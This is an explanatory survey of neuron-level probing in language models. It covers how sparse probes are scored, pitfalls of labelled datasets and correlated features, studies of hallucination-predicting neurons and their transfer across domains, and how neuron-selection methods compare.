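# The limits of neuron-level probing: causal use, implementation choices and transfer to larger models

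## What a neuron-level probe measures

Neuron-level probing is a method for finding which individual units of a neural network respond to a chosen property of the input. A researcher runs a language model on text labeled to show where the property is present, records the activity of the model's internal units, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from a handful of those units. If the classifier also does well on new text, those units carry information about the property.

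*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The vectors inside a network are hard to interpret, but if a classifier can predict "past tense" from one, we know the vector contains that information. Such classifiers normally use the whole vector. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) strictly limits how many neurons the classifier can use, so a good score also indicates where in the network the information is.

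### Neurons and the MLP block

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Attention blocks carry information between tokens. MLP blocks, short for multi-layer perceptron, work on each token separately. Leaving aside a normalisation step, an MLP block takes the stream vector h and computes

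a = φ(W_in h + b_in)

h′ = h + W_out a + b_out

The matrix W_in turns h into a longer vector, the function φ acts on each number in that vector separately, and W_out maps the result back to the length of the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of a, and its activation is its value on a given token. In the smallest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the stream has 512 coordinates and each of the six layers has 2,048 neurons. In the largest, the stream has 4,096 coordinates and each of the 32 layers has 16,384 neurons. Some newer models, such as Llama 3, use a gated block, where each activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which has passed through a nonlinear function. A neuron in these models is one coordinate of the vector of products.

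For most vectors in a transformer, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. For example, if we rotate the residual stream's coordinate system and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, the new coordinates are mixtures of the old ones, but the model computes the same outputs.

The hidden layer of an MLP block does not allow this, because φ acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the layer has just two neurons. The input (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If the input is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, researchers call this coordinate system a privileged basis. It makes training more likely to line up meaningful properties with single neurons, but does not guarantee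 it.

There is some evidence that neurons are a better unit of analysis than other coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers of a one-billion-parameter model, the 50 best single neurons recognised compound words such as "social security" better than the 50 best directions in a randomly rotated coordinate system. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates taken after W_out. With a better method for scoring each unit's influence, about 200 neurons were nearly enough. They needed a similar number of units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active units. Arora and colleagues hypothesise that the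 privileged basis explains their results, but most of their comparison rests on one narrow grammatical task.

### From labelled text to a score

Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as a passage being in French or a token being a past-tense verb. The word is also commonly used for the structure inside the model that corresponds to such a property, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), but here it always means the property. A feature dataset is text whose tokens or passages carry a label z, equal to 1 where the feature is present and 0 where it is absent. When the label applies to a whole passage, as a language label does, the researcher can average each neuron's activation over the passage and treat the average as a single data point.

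A k-sparse probe then estimates the probability of the label from at most k neurons of a layer:

p(z = 1) = sigmoid(w·a_S + b), where S holds at most k neurons

Here a_S lists the activations of the neurons in S, w contains their weights, b is a constant, and sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on one neuron. If w = 2 and b = −3, the probability exceeds 0.5 when the activation exceeds 1.5, and an activation of 3 gives a probability of about 0.95. Finding the best S is the hard part because a layer of 2,048 neurons already contains more than two million pairs, so researchers rely on shortcuts.

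Besides helping to locate the feature, the cap on k limits what the classifier can learn on its own. A large, flexible classifier can memorise its training examples or compute the feature from simpler information in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about the network. A weighted sum of three numbers can do little of either. A penalty on the size of the weights can act as an implicit cap. *H-Neurons* (2025), which searches for neurons associated with false answers, uses a classifier with the same sigmoid form but starts with every neuron in the model, measured by its contribution, and the penalty drives most of the weights to zero.

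To score a probe, the researcher applies it to held-out data, text that played no part in training. Suppose there are 1,000 test passages and 100 are French. The probe marks 120 as French, and 90 of those really are. Its precision, the share of its positive calls that are right, is 90/120 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 90/100 = 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

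Plain accuracy would be 96 per cent, but this overstates the probe's performance, because a probe that never predicted "French" would reach 90 per cent without finding any French. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made F1 their main measure.

### More features than neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. If every neuron were monosemantic, probing would only require finding the right neuron, but a layer of d such neurons can represent only d features, and text contains far more, including every common phrase and well-known name. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

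Gurnee and colleagues show how an ordinary vector can store more features than it has dimensions, using a construction similar to one from earlier work on toy models. Five features sit at equal angles around a circle, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. To read a feature back, they measure how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction, subtract a fixed offset, and replace any negative result with zero. With the right radius and offset, one active feature reads as exactly 1 and the other four as 0, so five features fit into two dimensions without loss as long as only one is active. If two features 144 degrees apart are active, both read 0, while the inactive feature between them reads about 0.45. Researchers call this interference.

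Compound words avoid most of this problem, because a token cannot complete both "social security" and "prime factors". Gurnee and colleagues also found their clearest case among compound words. In one early layer, three neurons each fired on "social security" and on many other things, but their sum separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else they examined. Even so, polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, and cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found polysemantic neurons even when there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

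Polysemantic neurons can make a probe's score misleading. Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that picked out a compound word almost perfectly in the labelled data. The same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, but the researchers saw this only when they looked through a much wider body of text, because the labelled data did not contain those phrases.

### The 2023 study and its stated limits

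Gurnee and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of openly released models from the research group EleutherAI. They used seven sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, or from 12,288 neurons to 524,288. All seven had learned from the same text in the same order. The features numbered more than 100, all of them yes-or-no questions, in ten collections:

- part of speech, grammatical dependency, and word form such as tense or number;
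- the natural language of a passage, the programming language of a source file, and the collection a document came from;
- surface properties of tokens such as capital letters, compound words, and elements of LaTeX, the typesetting language of scientific papers;
- facts about people named in the text, such as occupation or whether they are alive.

For each combination of model, feature, layer and selection method, they trained probes over a range of k and scored them on held-out data. When a neuron stood out, they recorded its activations on larger bodies of text and checked what else activated it. They report seemingly dedicated neurons for broad properties like "this is French", mostly in the middle layers, and heavy superposition in the early layers. The effect of model size on these patterns varies by feature.

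They write that probing gives limited insight into causation, and that its results are highly sensitive to implementation details and to anomalies, misspecifications and spurious correlations in the dataset. Larger models may also represent more specific features than smaller ones, so a dataset built for one model size may be unreliable for another. Yet they also list reuse as a strength, saying that a finished dataset can serve for any model, apart from features that depend on how the model splits text into tokens. The two remarks are compatible, because a researcher can always run a new model on old text and obtain a score, even if the old labels no longer match what the new model's neurons respond to.

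They add that a sparse probe may miss important neurons that duplicate one already chosen, and that it cannot detect a feature built up across several layers. Belinkov points out that someone must first decide which property to look for. Some neurons have functions that no property of the input describes. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reviews findings on neurons that regulate how confident the model's prediction is, and a dataset of French and English passages is poorly suited to finding them.

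### Four claims

When someone reports a "French neuron", the phrase can carry any of four claims, each asking more of the evidence than the one before:

1. The selected neurons predict the label on held-out data.
2. They respond to this feature, and not to something that accompanies it in the dataset.
3. The model uses them for this feature, so that changing their activations changes the output in the way the feature predicts.
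4. The same holds in another model.

A neuron can predict a label without responding to the feature itself. In the French case, Gurnee and colleagues drew their passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and they warn that their probes could be picking up a style or a topic rather than a language. A high F1 on more passages from the same source would not rule this out.

A probe's score does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects, because, as Belinkov points out, the probe is trained separately from the model and without reference to the model's predictions. If the weights in W_out through which a neuron writes to the residual stream were set to zero, the neuron could no longer affect anything, but its activation and the probe's score would not change. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the model uses this" among the claims that probing alone cannot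 support, and recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for experiments that intervene on the activations.

To say that a probing result transfers to another model is to make the same claim about both models. The claim may be that neurons in the second model also predict the label, or that the second model also uses those neurons, and these need different evidence.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for neurons associated with false answers on Gemma 3 4B, a model with 348,160 neurons. Nine neurons were enough to tell consistently right from consistently wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.81 (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5). Silencing the nine lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a real but small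 effect, given that silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected had close substitutes among the neurons left out, and no neuron appeared in all three selections. The study therefore gives good evidence that the neurons predict false answers, modest evidence that the model uses them, and weak evidence that these particular neurons are special.

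A probe directly measures only prediction, and even its prediction scores need careful reading. A sparse probe can score low even when the information is present. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that marks false statements, sparse probes did poorly, but a probe with about 1,024 neurons reached 90 per cent accuracy. A high score depends on the dataset. The French probe with an F1 of 0.82 found 90 per cent of the French passages and wrongly flagged one in thirty of the others, in text where one passage in ten was French. If only one passage in a hundred were French, the same probe on the same model would still find 90 per cent of them, but false alarms would outnumber hits by more than three to one. Precision would drop to 0.21 and F1 to 0.35.

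## Building the labelled dataset

Changing either the positive or the negative examples in a dataset can lead a researcher to identify different neurons in the same model.

### Choosing the negatives

Suppose we want to find neurons that respond to politicians. Gurnee and colleagues use this example to show that choosing what to compare politicians with is harder than collecting their names.

The dataset could compare politicians with other people. A neuron for politicians would separate the two groups, but so would a neuron that responds to anything political, because none of the other people are political. The phrase "The Democratic Party" would tell the two neurons apart, but a dataset of people's names does not contain it. If the dataset instead compared politicians with random tokens, the politics neuron would still separate the groups well, because few random tokens are political. A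 neuron that responds to people in general would now do so too, because very few random tokens name a person.

A better dataset would include two kinds of negative examples: people who are not politicians, and political phrases that do not name anyone. Even then, a neuron that responds to people in the news might be mistaken for one that detects politicians, because each group of negatives rules out only the confusions it contains examples of.

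In their 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on facts about people and found neurons that seemed to respond to particular kinds of athlete. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, including athletes' names. The apparent hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

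Negatives that closely resemble the positives are not enough either. For the compound word "social security", the researchers used word pairs that shared one of its words, such as "social" followed by a different word. This ruled out neurons that respond to "social" or "security" alone, but not the polysemantic neurons described earlier. A dataset therefore needs close negatives for the confusions a researcher can predict and a broad sample of ordinary text for the others.

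### Features that span several tokens

A label such as "French" or "Python comment" applies to a run of tokens, while a neuron has a separate activation on each token. If the neuron fires on every token in the run, the researcher can use any of them. But some neurons fire only at certain positions. Gurnee and colleagues cite evidence that when a model recalls a fact about someone, MLP neurons matter most at the last token of the name. A researcher who picked a token at random could easily miss the relevant activation.

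The usual solution is to take the mean or maximum activation over the whole run, but both discard information. For example, a French passage might have 20 tokens, four of them nouns. One neuron has an activation of 1 on every token, and another has an activation of 5 on each noun and 0 elsewhere. Both have a mean of 1, so a probe trained on means cannot distinguish the French neuron from the French-noun neuron. Their maximums differ, but the maximum is the same for a neuron that reaches 5 on one token and a neuron that reaches 5 on all 20.

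Gurnee and colleagues trained their language probes on activations averaged over each passage, then recorded the chosen neurons' activations token by token. The token-level recordings showed that their French neuron did not respond only to French nouns. The recordings also revealed exceptions that a passage-level label would hide. Many of the programming-language neurons do not fire inside code comments, and the French neuron fires on French names in non-French text.

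### Rare features

The French probe in the previous section lost most of its precision when French became rare. Many features are even rarer, yet researchers often test for them on balanced datasets, which have as many positives as negatives.

Suppose a neuron fires on 95 per cent of the tokens in paper titles and on 1 per cent of all other tokens. A balanced test set with 1,000 tokens of each kind gives 950 hits and 10 false alarms, so precision is 0.99, recall is 0.95 and F1 is 0.97. Now suppose that titles make up 0.5 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text. A sample of 200,000 tokens contains 1,000 title tokens and 199,000 others, so the neuron produces the same 950 hits but 1,990 false alarms. About two in three of its activations are now false alarms, which lowers precision to 0.32 and F1 to 0.48.

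Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of this kind when they probed for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section titles accounted for the rest. The researchers first compared how the neuron's activations were distributed on paper titles and on all other text. The other text is so varied that the section titles barely showed, and they became visible only when the researchers plotted raw counts.

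The false alarms in this case were all of one kind, so they are easy to test for once someone has noticed them. Suppose the 1 per cent in the worked example also consists entirely of section titles. A random sample of 1,000 negatives will contain about ten of them. If the researcher replaces the whole sample with 1,000 section-title tokens, the neuron fires on every one. Precision drops to 0.49 and F1 to 0.64, and the neuron would be better described as responding to headings.

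So the same neuron, with the same threshold, can have an F1 of 0.97, 0.48 or 0.64. The balanced set is useful for comparing neurons, but to learn what an activation usually means, we need text in its natural proportions. Even a large natural sample can miss a rare enough feature. Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking by hand at a neuron's strongest activations in kinds of text where the feature should hardly occur.

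### Correlated features

Political phrases that do not name a politician are easy to find, but other features are much harder to separate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study what happens to a probe when two labels usually occur together. They measure the correlation with κ, the share of examples on which two yes-or-no labels agree. A κ of 0.5 means the labels are uncorrelated, and a κ of 1 means they always match.

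One dataset consists of pairs of sentences, labelled for whether the second contradicts the first. Contradicting sentences contain words like "no" and "never" unusually often. If a model's activations carry information about contradiction but none about negation words, a probe for negation can still score well by detecting contradiction. Its accuracy can reach 80 per cent if the two labels agree on 80 per cent of examples, and 90 per cent if they agree on 90 per cent. The more strongly the labels correlate, the more the probe's accuracy wrongly suggests that the activations contain information about negation.

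Kumar and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret an experiment in which they trained a classifier to discard information about negation. A probe's accuracy on negation levelled off above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, at a value that rose with κ. They point out that this would happen even if the training had removed negation completely, because contradiction would still predict it. However, an accuracy of κ does not prove that negation is gone, and a separate measure indicated that the classifier still relied on it to some extent.

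Kumar and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when the activations contain the feature and the feature predicts the label perfectly. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression, which most neuron-level probes use, approaches the same solution if it is trained for long enough on examples that a linear boundary can separate.

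A small example shows why. Let the first coordinate of each point track negation and the second track contradiction:

- examples with negation lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1);
- examples without negation lie at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1).

The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four points correctly, with a margin of 1. The sign of the sum of the two coordinates also classifies them all correctly, with every point √2 (about 1.41) from the boundary. Training selects the wider margin, so the probe gives contradiction as much weight as negation, although contradiction does not improve its accuracy.

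A non-zero weight is therefore poor evidence that a neuron responds to the labelled feature. Limiting the probe to one neuron would help in this example, because the first coordinate alone predicts every label correctly. Real neurons are seldom this accurate, so a neuron that responds to the correlated feature may predict the label better than any neuron that responds to the labelled feature.

The most direct remedy is to hold the correlated feature constant. A researcher can keep only the contradicting pairs and train the probe to find negation among them. Kumar and colleagues also propose a score for how far a probe relies on the correlation. It uses only the examples where the two labels disagree:

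spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the probe) / (accuracy of a clean probe)|

The clean probe is trained with the correlated feature held constant. If the original probe gets 60 per cent of these examples right and the clean probe gets 90 per cent, the score is about 0.33. Both remedies need labels for the correlated feature and enough examples that break the pattern. With κ at 0.95, a dataset of 10,000 examples contains only 500 that do.

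Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, suggest reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a set of features, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They then leave out one feature, fit the regression again, and see how much more of the variation in the activations remains unexplained:

contribution of a feature = unexplained share without it − unexplained share with all features

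In their example, many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe that seems to detect nouns may only be recognising particular words. The encoding probe takes both the words and their categories as inputs. If removing the categories makes the prediction no worse, they add nothing to what the words already explain.

Shen and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a text model, and to several versions of the speech model wav2vec2. The unexplained share of the activations increased most when they removed information about words, but it also increased when they removed syntax and kept the words. They concluded that these models represent syntax beyond what individual words can account for. They also found that a feature can be easy to decode without explaining much of the activations. Ordinary probes on the basic wav2vec2 model identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent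 balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, yet the speech sound explained more of the activations than the speaker did.

The encoding probe still requires a researcher to choose the right features in advance. It could have separated titles from section titles only if the researcher had labelled section titles, in which case they could have used those as negatives instead. When two features always occur together, removing either one changes nothing, and the method cannot show which of them matters. Shen and colleagues add that the size of a feature's contribution depends on how richly the researcher describes it. They described words by standard word vectors, so the regression may attribute to syntax some information about words that those vectors miss. The method is also linear and purely observational, so it cannot show that the model uses a feature. Shen and colleagues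 predicted the output vectors of whole layers, not neurons, although the same regression could predict a single neuron's activation.

### Hallucination neurons and their labels

A hallucination is a false or unfounded statement that a language model makes fluently and confidently. When researchers look for neurons that predict hallucinations, their results can depend heavily on what the labels mean.

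*H-Neurons* used general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question from the model, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o marked the words in each response that gave the answer. For every neuron, the researchers divided the length of the vector it adds to its layer's output by the length of the whole output, and averaged this ratio over the answer words.

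Only the answer words of wrong responses counted as positive. The negatives included the answer words of correct responses, to rule out neurons that respond to any factual claim, and the remaining words of all responses, to rule out neurons that are active throughout. This careful design still leaves some correlates in place. Questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten are probably about more obscure things than questions it always gets right, so a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could also distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

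The researchers then tested the classifiers on new datasets, in six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 79 per cent on TriviaQA, 69 per cent on questions typed into a search engine (NQ-Open), and 71 per cent on biomedical questions (BioASQ). On questions about things that do not exist, it ranged from 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 97 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The label has a different meaning for these questions, because the only honest response is to decline to answer. In one model, Mistral 7B, even randomly chosen neurons reached 81 per cent on them.

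Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested domains much further from trivia. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on each of six domains and tested it on all six. The mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, which is barely better than guessing. The gap appeared in all five models. The table shows averages over the models, and the last column is also averaged over the five classifiers trained on other domains.

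| Domain | Task | Answer format | AUROC, same domain | AUROC, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Trivia questions | Free text | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | Identifying what a court held | One of five | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Sentiment of a sentence | One of three | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | School science questions | One of four | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | Everyday moral judgements | One of two | 0.846 | 0.574 |
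| Code | Detecting vulnerabilities | One of two | 0.585 | 0.515 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature and that different kinds of knowledge involve different groups of neurons. They acknowledge that differences in behaviour between domains could come from prompts and answer formats, but argue that finding different predictive neurons shows that the difference lies in the model's computation. This does not follow, because the model also processes prompts and answer formats internally, and a probe will select neurons that respond to them if they help to predict the label.

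In their experiment, the subject, the task, the answer format and the meaning of the label all change together. They count any answer that disagrees with the benchmark as a hallucination. In TriviaQA, this usually means that the model has stated something false. In the financial dataset, it may mean that the model called a sentence positive when the benchmark label is neutral, a mistake that few people would call a hallucination.

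Answer formats could also explain the most surprising results, in which a classifier did worse than guessing. In Nemotron 4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as a sign that the neurons predicting errors in one domain predict correct answers in the other. A simpler explanation would be that the model answers "yes" too often on code and "no" too often on moral questions. Neurons that respond to a "yes" answer would then predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, even if they had nothing to do with hallucination. The published averages do not show whether this happened, but comparing the classifiers separately on "yes" and "no" answers would test it.

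Law and science transferred best to each other, at 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured reasoning. Law and science are also the only two multiple-choice question sets. A shared format alone cannot explain the transfer, since morality and code both offer two options and hardly transfer. However, the code classifiers were weak even on code, so they had little to transfer.

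A classifier can transfer better when the subject changes but the task stays the same. *H-Neurons* trained classifiers on TriviaQA for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, as did Vaddi and Vaddi. In *H-Neurons*, moving to open-ended biomedical questions lowered accuracy by only 3 and 4 percentage points. In Vaddi and Vaddi, moving to multiple-choice legal questions changed both the subject and the task, and AUROC fell from 0.824 to 0.576 and from 0.805 to 0.571.

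Cavus and colleagues used open-ended questions and one labelling rule for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. On Gemma 3 4B, all six transfers between these datasets did better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The mean AUROC was about 0.73 between datasets and 0.83 within a dataset, a gap less than half as large as the one Vaddi and Vaddi found. The comparison is imperfect because Cavus and colleagues studied a different model and dropped every question with mixed results, which probably made the remaining ones easier to classify. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas the original study excluded them.

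Their results also show that a classifier can transfer even when the selected neurons differ. The neurons selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open did not overlap, yet the NQ-Open classifier scored 0.809 on BioASQ. A low transfer score and a different list of neurons are therefore separate findings, and neither alone establishes a different mechanism. Even within a single domain, Vaddi and Vaddi found only moderate overlap between the lists after changing the random seed.

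Their own study contains some evidence about the effect of format. They repeated the experiment with the same questions but used prompts that asked the models to reason step by step. For trivia questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron 4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. The subject matter stayed the same, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of format because a new prompt can also change which answers are wrong.

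The neurons' role is uncertain. *H-Neurons* found that amplifying them generally made models more willing to accept false premises and misleading context, and suggests that they reflect a tendency to comply with the user. If so, they might predict errors well when a model can admit ignorance instead of answering, but badly when it has to pick one of five options. This would produce a transfer gap between tasks even without a separate mechanism for each subject.

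Vaddi and Vaddi are right to warn that a detector trained on trivia may fail on a different task. Their test sets had only 26 to 264 examples, but the gap is too large and consistent to be likely due to chance. The evidence for separate mechanisms is much weaker. A better test would use both open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same facts, and one format and labelling rule for legal, scientific and medical questions.

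Vaddi and Vaddi found no steady relationship between model size and the transfer gap. The gap was 0.201 in the smallest model (3 billion parameters) and 0.160 in the largest (8 billion). The widest gap, 0.294, was in a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The range of sizes is narrow and each model came from a different developer, so differences in training could easily hide an effect of size.

*H-Neurons* includes a smaller and a larger model from each of three developers, and its figures suggest that the classifiers lose more accuracy on new datasets in the larger models. When the classifiers moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points in the smaller models and by 10 to 16 in the larger ones. On BioASQ, it fell by 3 to 6 points in the smaller models and by 8 to 12 in the larger ones. However, accuracy on TriviaQA was higher in the larger models, so it had further to fall.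 The labelled datasets also differed between models, because the labels came from each model's own answers. A 70-billion-parameter model fails on different questions from an 8-billion-parameter model, and its "always wrong" group probably contains harder ones.

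## Selecting the neurons

Once the dataset is ready, the researcher has to choose which neurons the probe may use. A layer with 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion sets of three and about 7.6 × 10²¹ sets of eight. A computer that trained a million probes a second would need about 240 million years to try every set of eight. Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that always finds it without the search time growing impractically fast as the layer gets larger.

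It would be much easier if the best pair always contained the best single neuron, but it need not. Suppose half the tokens in a dataset are French and the layer has three neurons:

- Neuron A responds to French and to position in the text. Its activation is n + 1 on French tokens and n on other tokens, where n is 0, 1, 2 or 3 depending on the position.
- Neuron B responds only to position, so its activation is n.
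- Neuron C responds only to French, but unreliably. Its activation is 1 on 80 per cent of French tokens and 20 per cent of other tokens, and 0 on the rest.

C is the best single neuron, with an accuracy of 80 per cent. A threshold on A reaches at most 62.5 per cent, and B alone is no better than guessing. But the best pair is A and B, because A minus B is 1 on French tokens and 0 on all others.

### Six selection methods

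The simplest method scores each neuron by the difference between its class means:

score of neuron j = mean activation where the feature is present − mean activation where it is absent

The researcher keeps the k neurons with the highest scores. In the example, A scores 1, C scores 0.6 and B scores 0. A ranks first even though C is more accurate, because A's activations vary over a wider range and the score doesn't adjust for this. The F-statistic does, by comparing the difference with the spread inside each class, and it ranks C first. Gurnee and colleagues describe the score as an absolute difference in their main text, but the formula in their appendix is signed. A signed score gives the lowest ranks to neurons that become inactive when the feature is present.

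Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation a reduces uncertainty about the label z:

I(a; z) = H(z) − H(z | a)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(z | a) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. In the example, C scores 0.28 bits, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0. Mutual information can also detect a neuron with medium activations on French and very low or very high activations on everything else, but a linear probe on that neuron has only one threshold, so it cannot make full use of the information. The score is slow to estimate from a finite sample. Like the difference of means, it is computed for each neuron separately and so misses B.

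An L1-regularised probe considers all the neurons together. Training minimises

loss + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

and the researcher ranks neurons by the size of their weights. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons with non-zero weights. With a small λ, the probe finds the useful pair, giving A and B large weights of opposite sign and C almost none. With a very large λ, every weight is zero. As λ falls from there, the first neuron to gain a weight is the one with the largest difference of means, which is A. If the researcher has first rescaled all neurons to have the same spread, it is C. The ranking therefore depends on both the penalty and the scaling.

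*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examines a greedy selection method that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced in 2020. The method uses a probe that fits a multivariate normal distribution to the activations of each class, then assigns a new example to the class that makes its activations most likely. Each fitted distribution also gives the distribution for any subset of neurons, so the probe needs fitting only once. The search then repeatedly adds whichever neuron most improves the probe's performance.

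A greedy search that starts with neuron C cannot reach the pair of neurons A and B. The method also works badly when activations do not follow a bell curve. This is a particular concern for MLP neurons, whose activations have a huge spike near zero, as Gurnee and colleagues note.

Adaptive thresholding works in the opposite direction. Gurnee and colleagues train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, train a new probe on these, and repeat with a smaller k each time. This gives a result for every k on the schedule, and retraining lets the weights adjust after each cut. But once a neuron is dropped, it can't be selected again. In the example, the method correctly drops C when k falls to two, so only A and B are available when k falls to one.

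Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set directly. It trains a support vector machine that can use at most k neurons. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose training penalises examples on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. The algorithm calculates a bound on how well any set of that size could do, then tightens the bound until it matches the best set found so far. This proves that no other set is better, but it can take a long time.

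The table shows which neurons each approach selects in the example, and the highest accuracy that a linear probe could reach with them.

| Method | One neuron | Accuracy | Two neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | A | 62.5% | A and C | 85% |
| F-statistic or mutual information | C | 80% | A and C | 85% |
| Greedy search | C | 80% | A and C | 85% |
| L1 weights with a small λ, or adaptive thresholding | A or B | 62.5% or 50% | A and B | 100% |
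| Optimal search | C | 80% | A and B | 100% |

### How the methods compare on real models

Gurnee and colleagues compared five of these scores, and a random choice of neurons, on all their models and features. After each selection, they trained a new logistic-regression probe on the chosen neurons. The table gives F1 on held-out data for the best-scoring layer, averaged over models and features. The comparison does not include adaptive thresholding or the Gaussian method.

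| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1-regularised probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

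The five scores differ by at most two percentage points in these columns, and the simplest is also the fastest. The L1 probe ranks last of the five with one neuron and first with eight. This fits the three-neuron example, where a neuron can have a large weight because of its partner but be a poor choice alone.

To save time, the researchers limited the comparison to the 1,024 neurons with the highest difference of means in each layer, and to only 50 for optimal sparse probing. This filter would probably remove a neuron like B, which is useful only in combination. It is also stricter in larger models, keeping half of each layer's neurons in the smallest model but only one in sixteen in the largest.

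Gurnee and colleagues recommend using a fast score to find promising layers and neurons, then an optimal method to refine and check the choice. For most purposes, their results support starting with the difference of means. But methods with similar F1 scores may have selected different neurons.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by training a probe on the top k and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov show that this confuses how well the ranking orders the neurons with how well the probe classifies using whatever neurons it gets.

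The experiments used M-BERT and XLM-R, two multilingual text models. A "neuron" here is one of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output vector, not a unit inside an MLP block. The tasks were to predict grammatical attributes such as tense, gender and part of speech in nine languages, from layers 2, 7 and 12. This gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer for each model.

For every combination, they ranked the neurons by the weights of a linear probe, by the greedy Gaussian method, and by differences of class means. They also reversed each ranking, putting the supposedly least informative neurons first, and added a random ranking. They then tested each of the seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. If accuracy measured only the quality of the ranking, a probe with a good ranking would always beat a probe with a random or reversed one.

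Almost half of the combinations matched this expectation. In the rest, one probe with a random or reversed ranking was more accurate than the other probe with its own best ranking. Sometimes this was the Gaussian probe, once it had enough neurons. In other cases the Gaussian probe's accuracy fell sharply, occasionally below that of always guessing the most common label, and the linear probe outperformed it even with a bad ranking. Antverg and Belinkov attribute these drops to activations that did not follow the bell curve the Gaussian probe assumes.

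The rankings had some value. With the same probe, the original ranking usually beat the random one, which usually beat the reversed one. But a researcher who compared only the two complete methods would often have credited a ranking with an advantage that came from the classifier.

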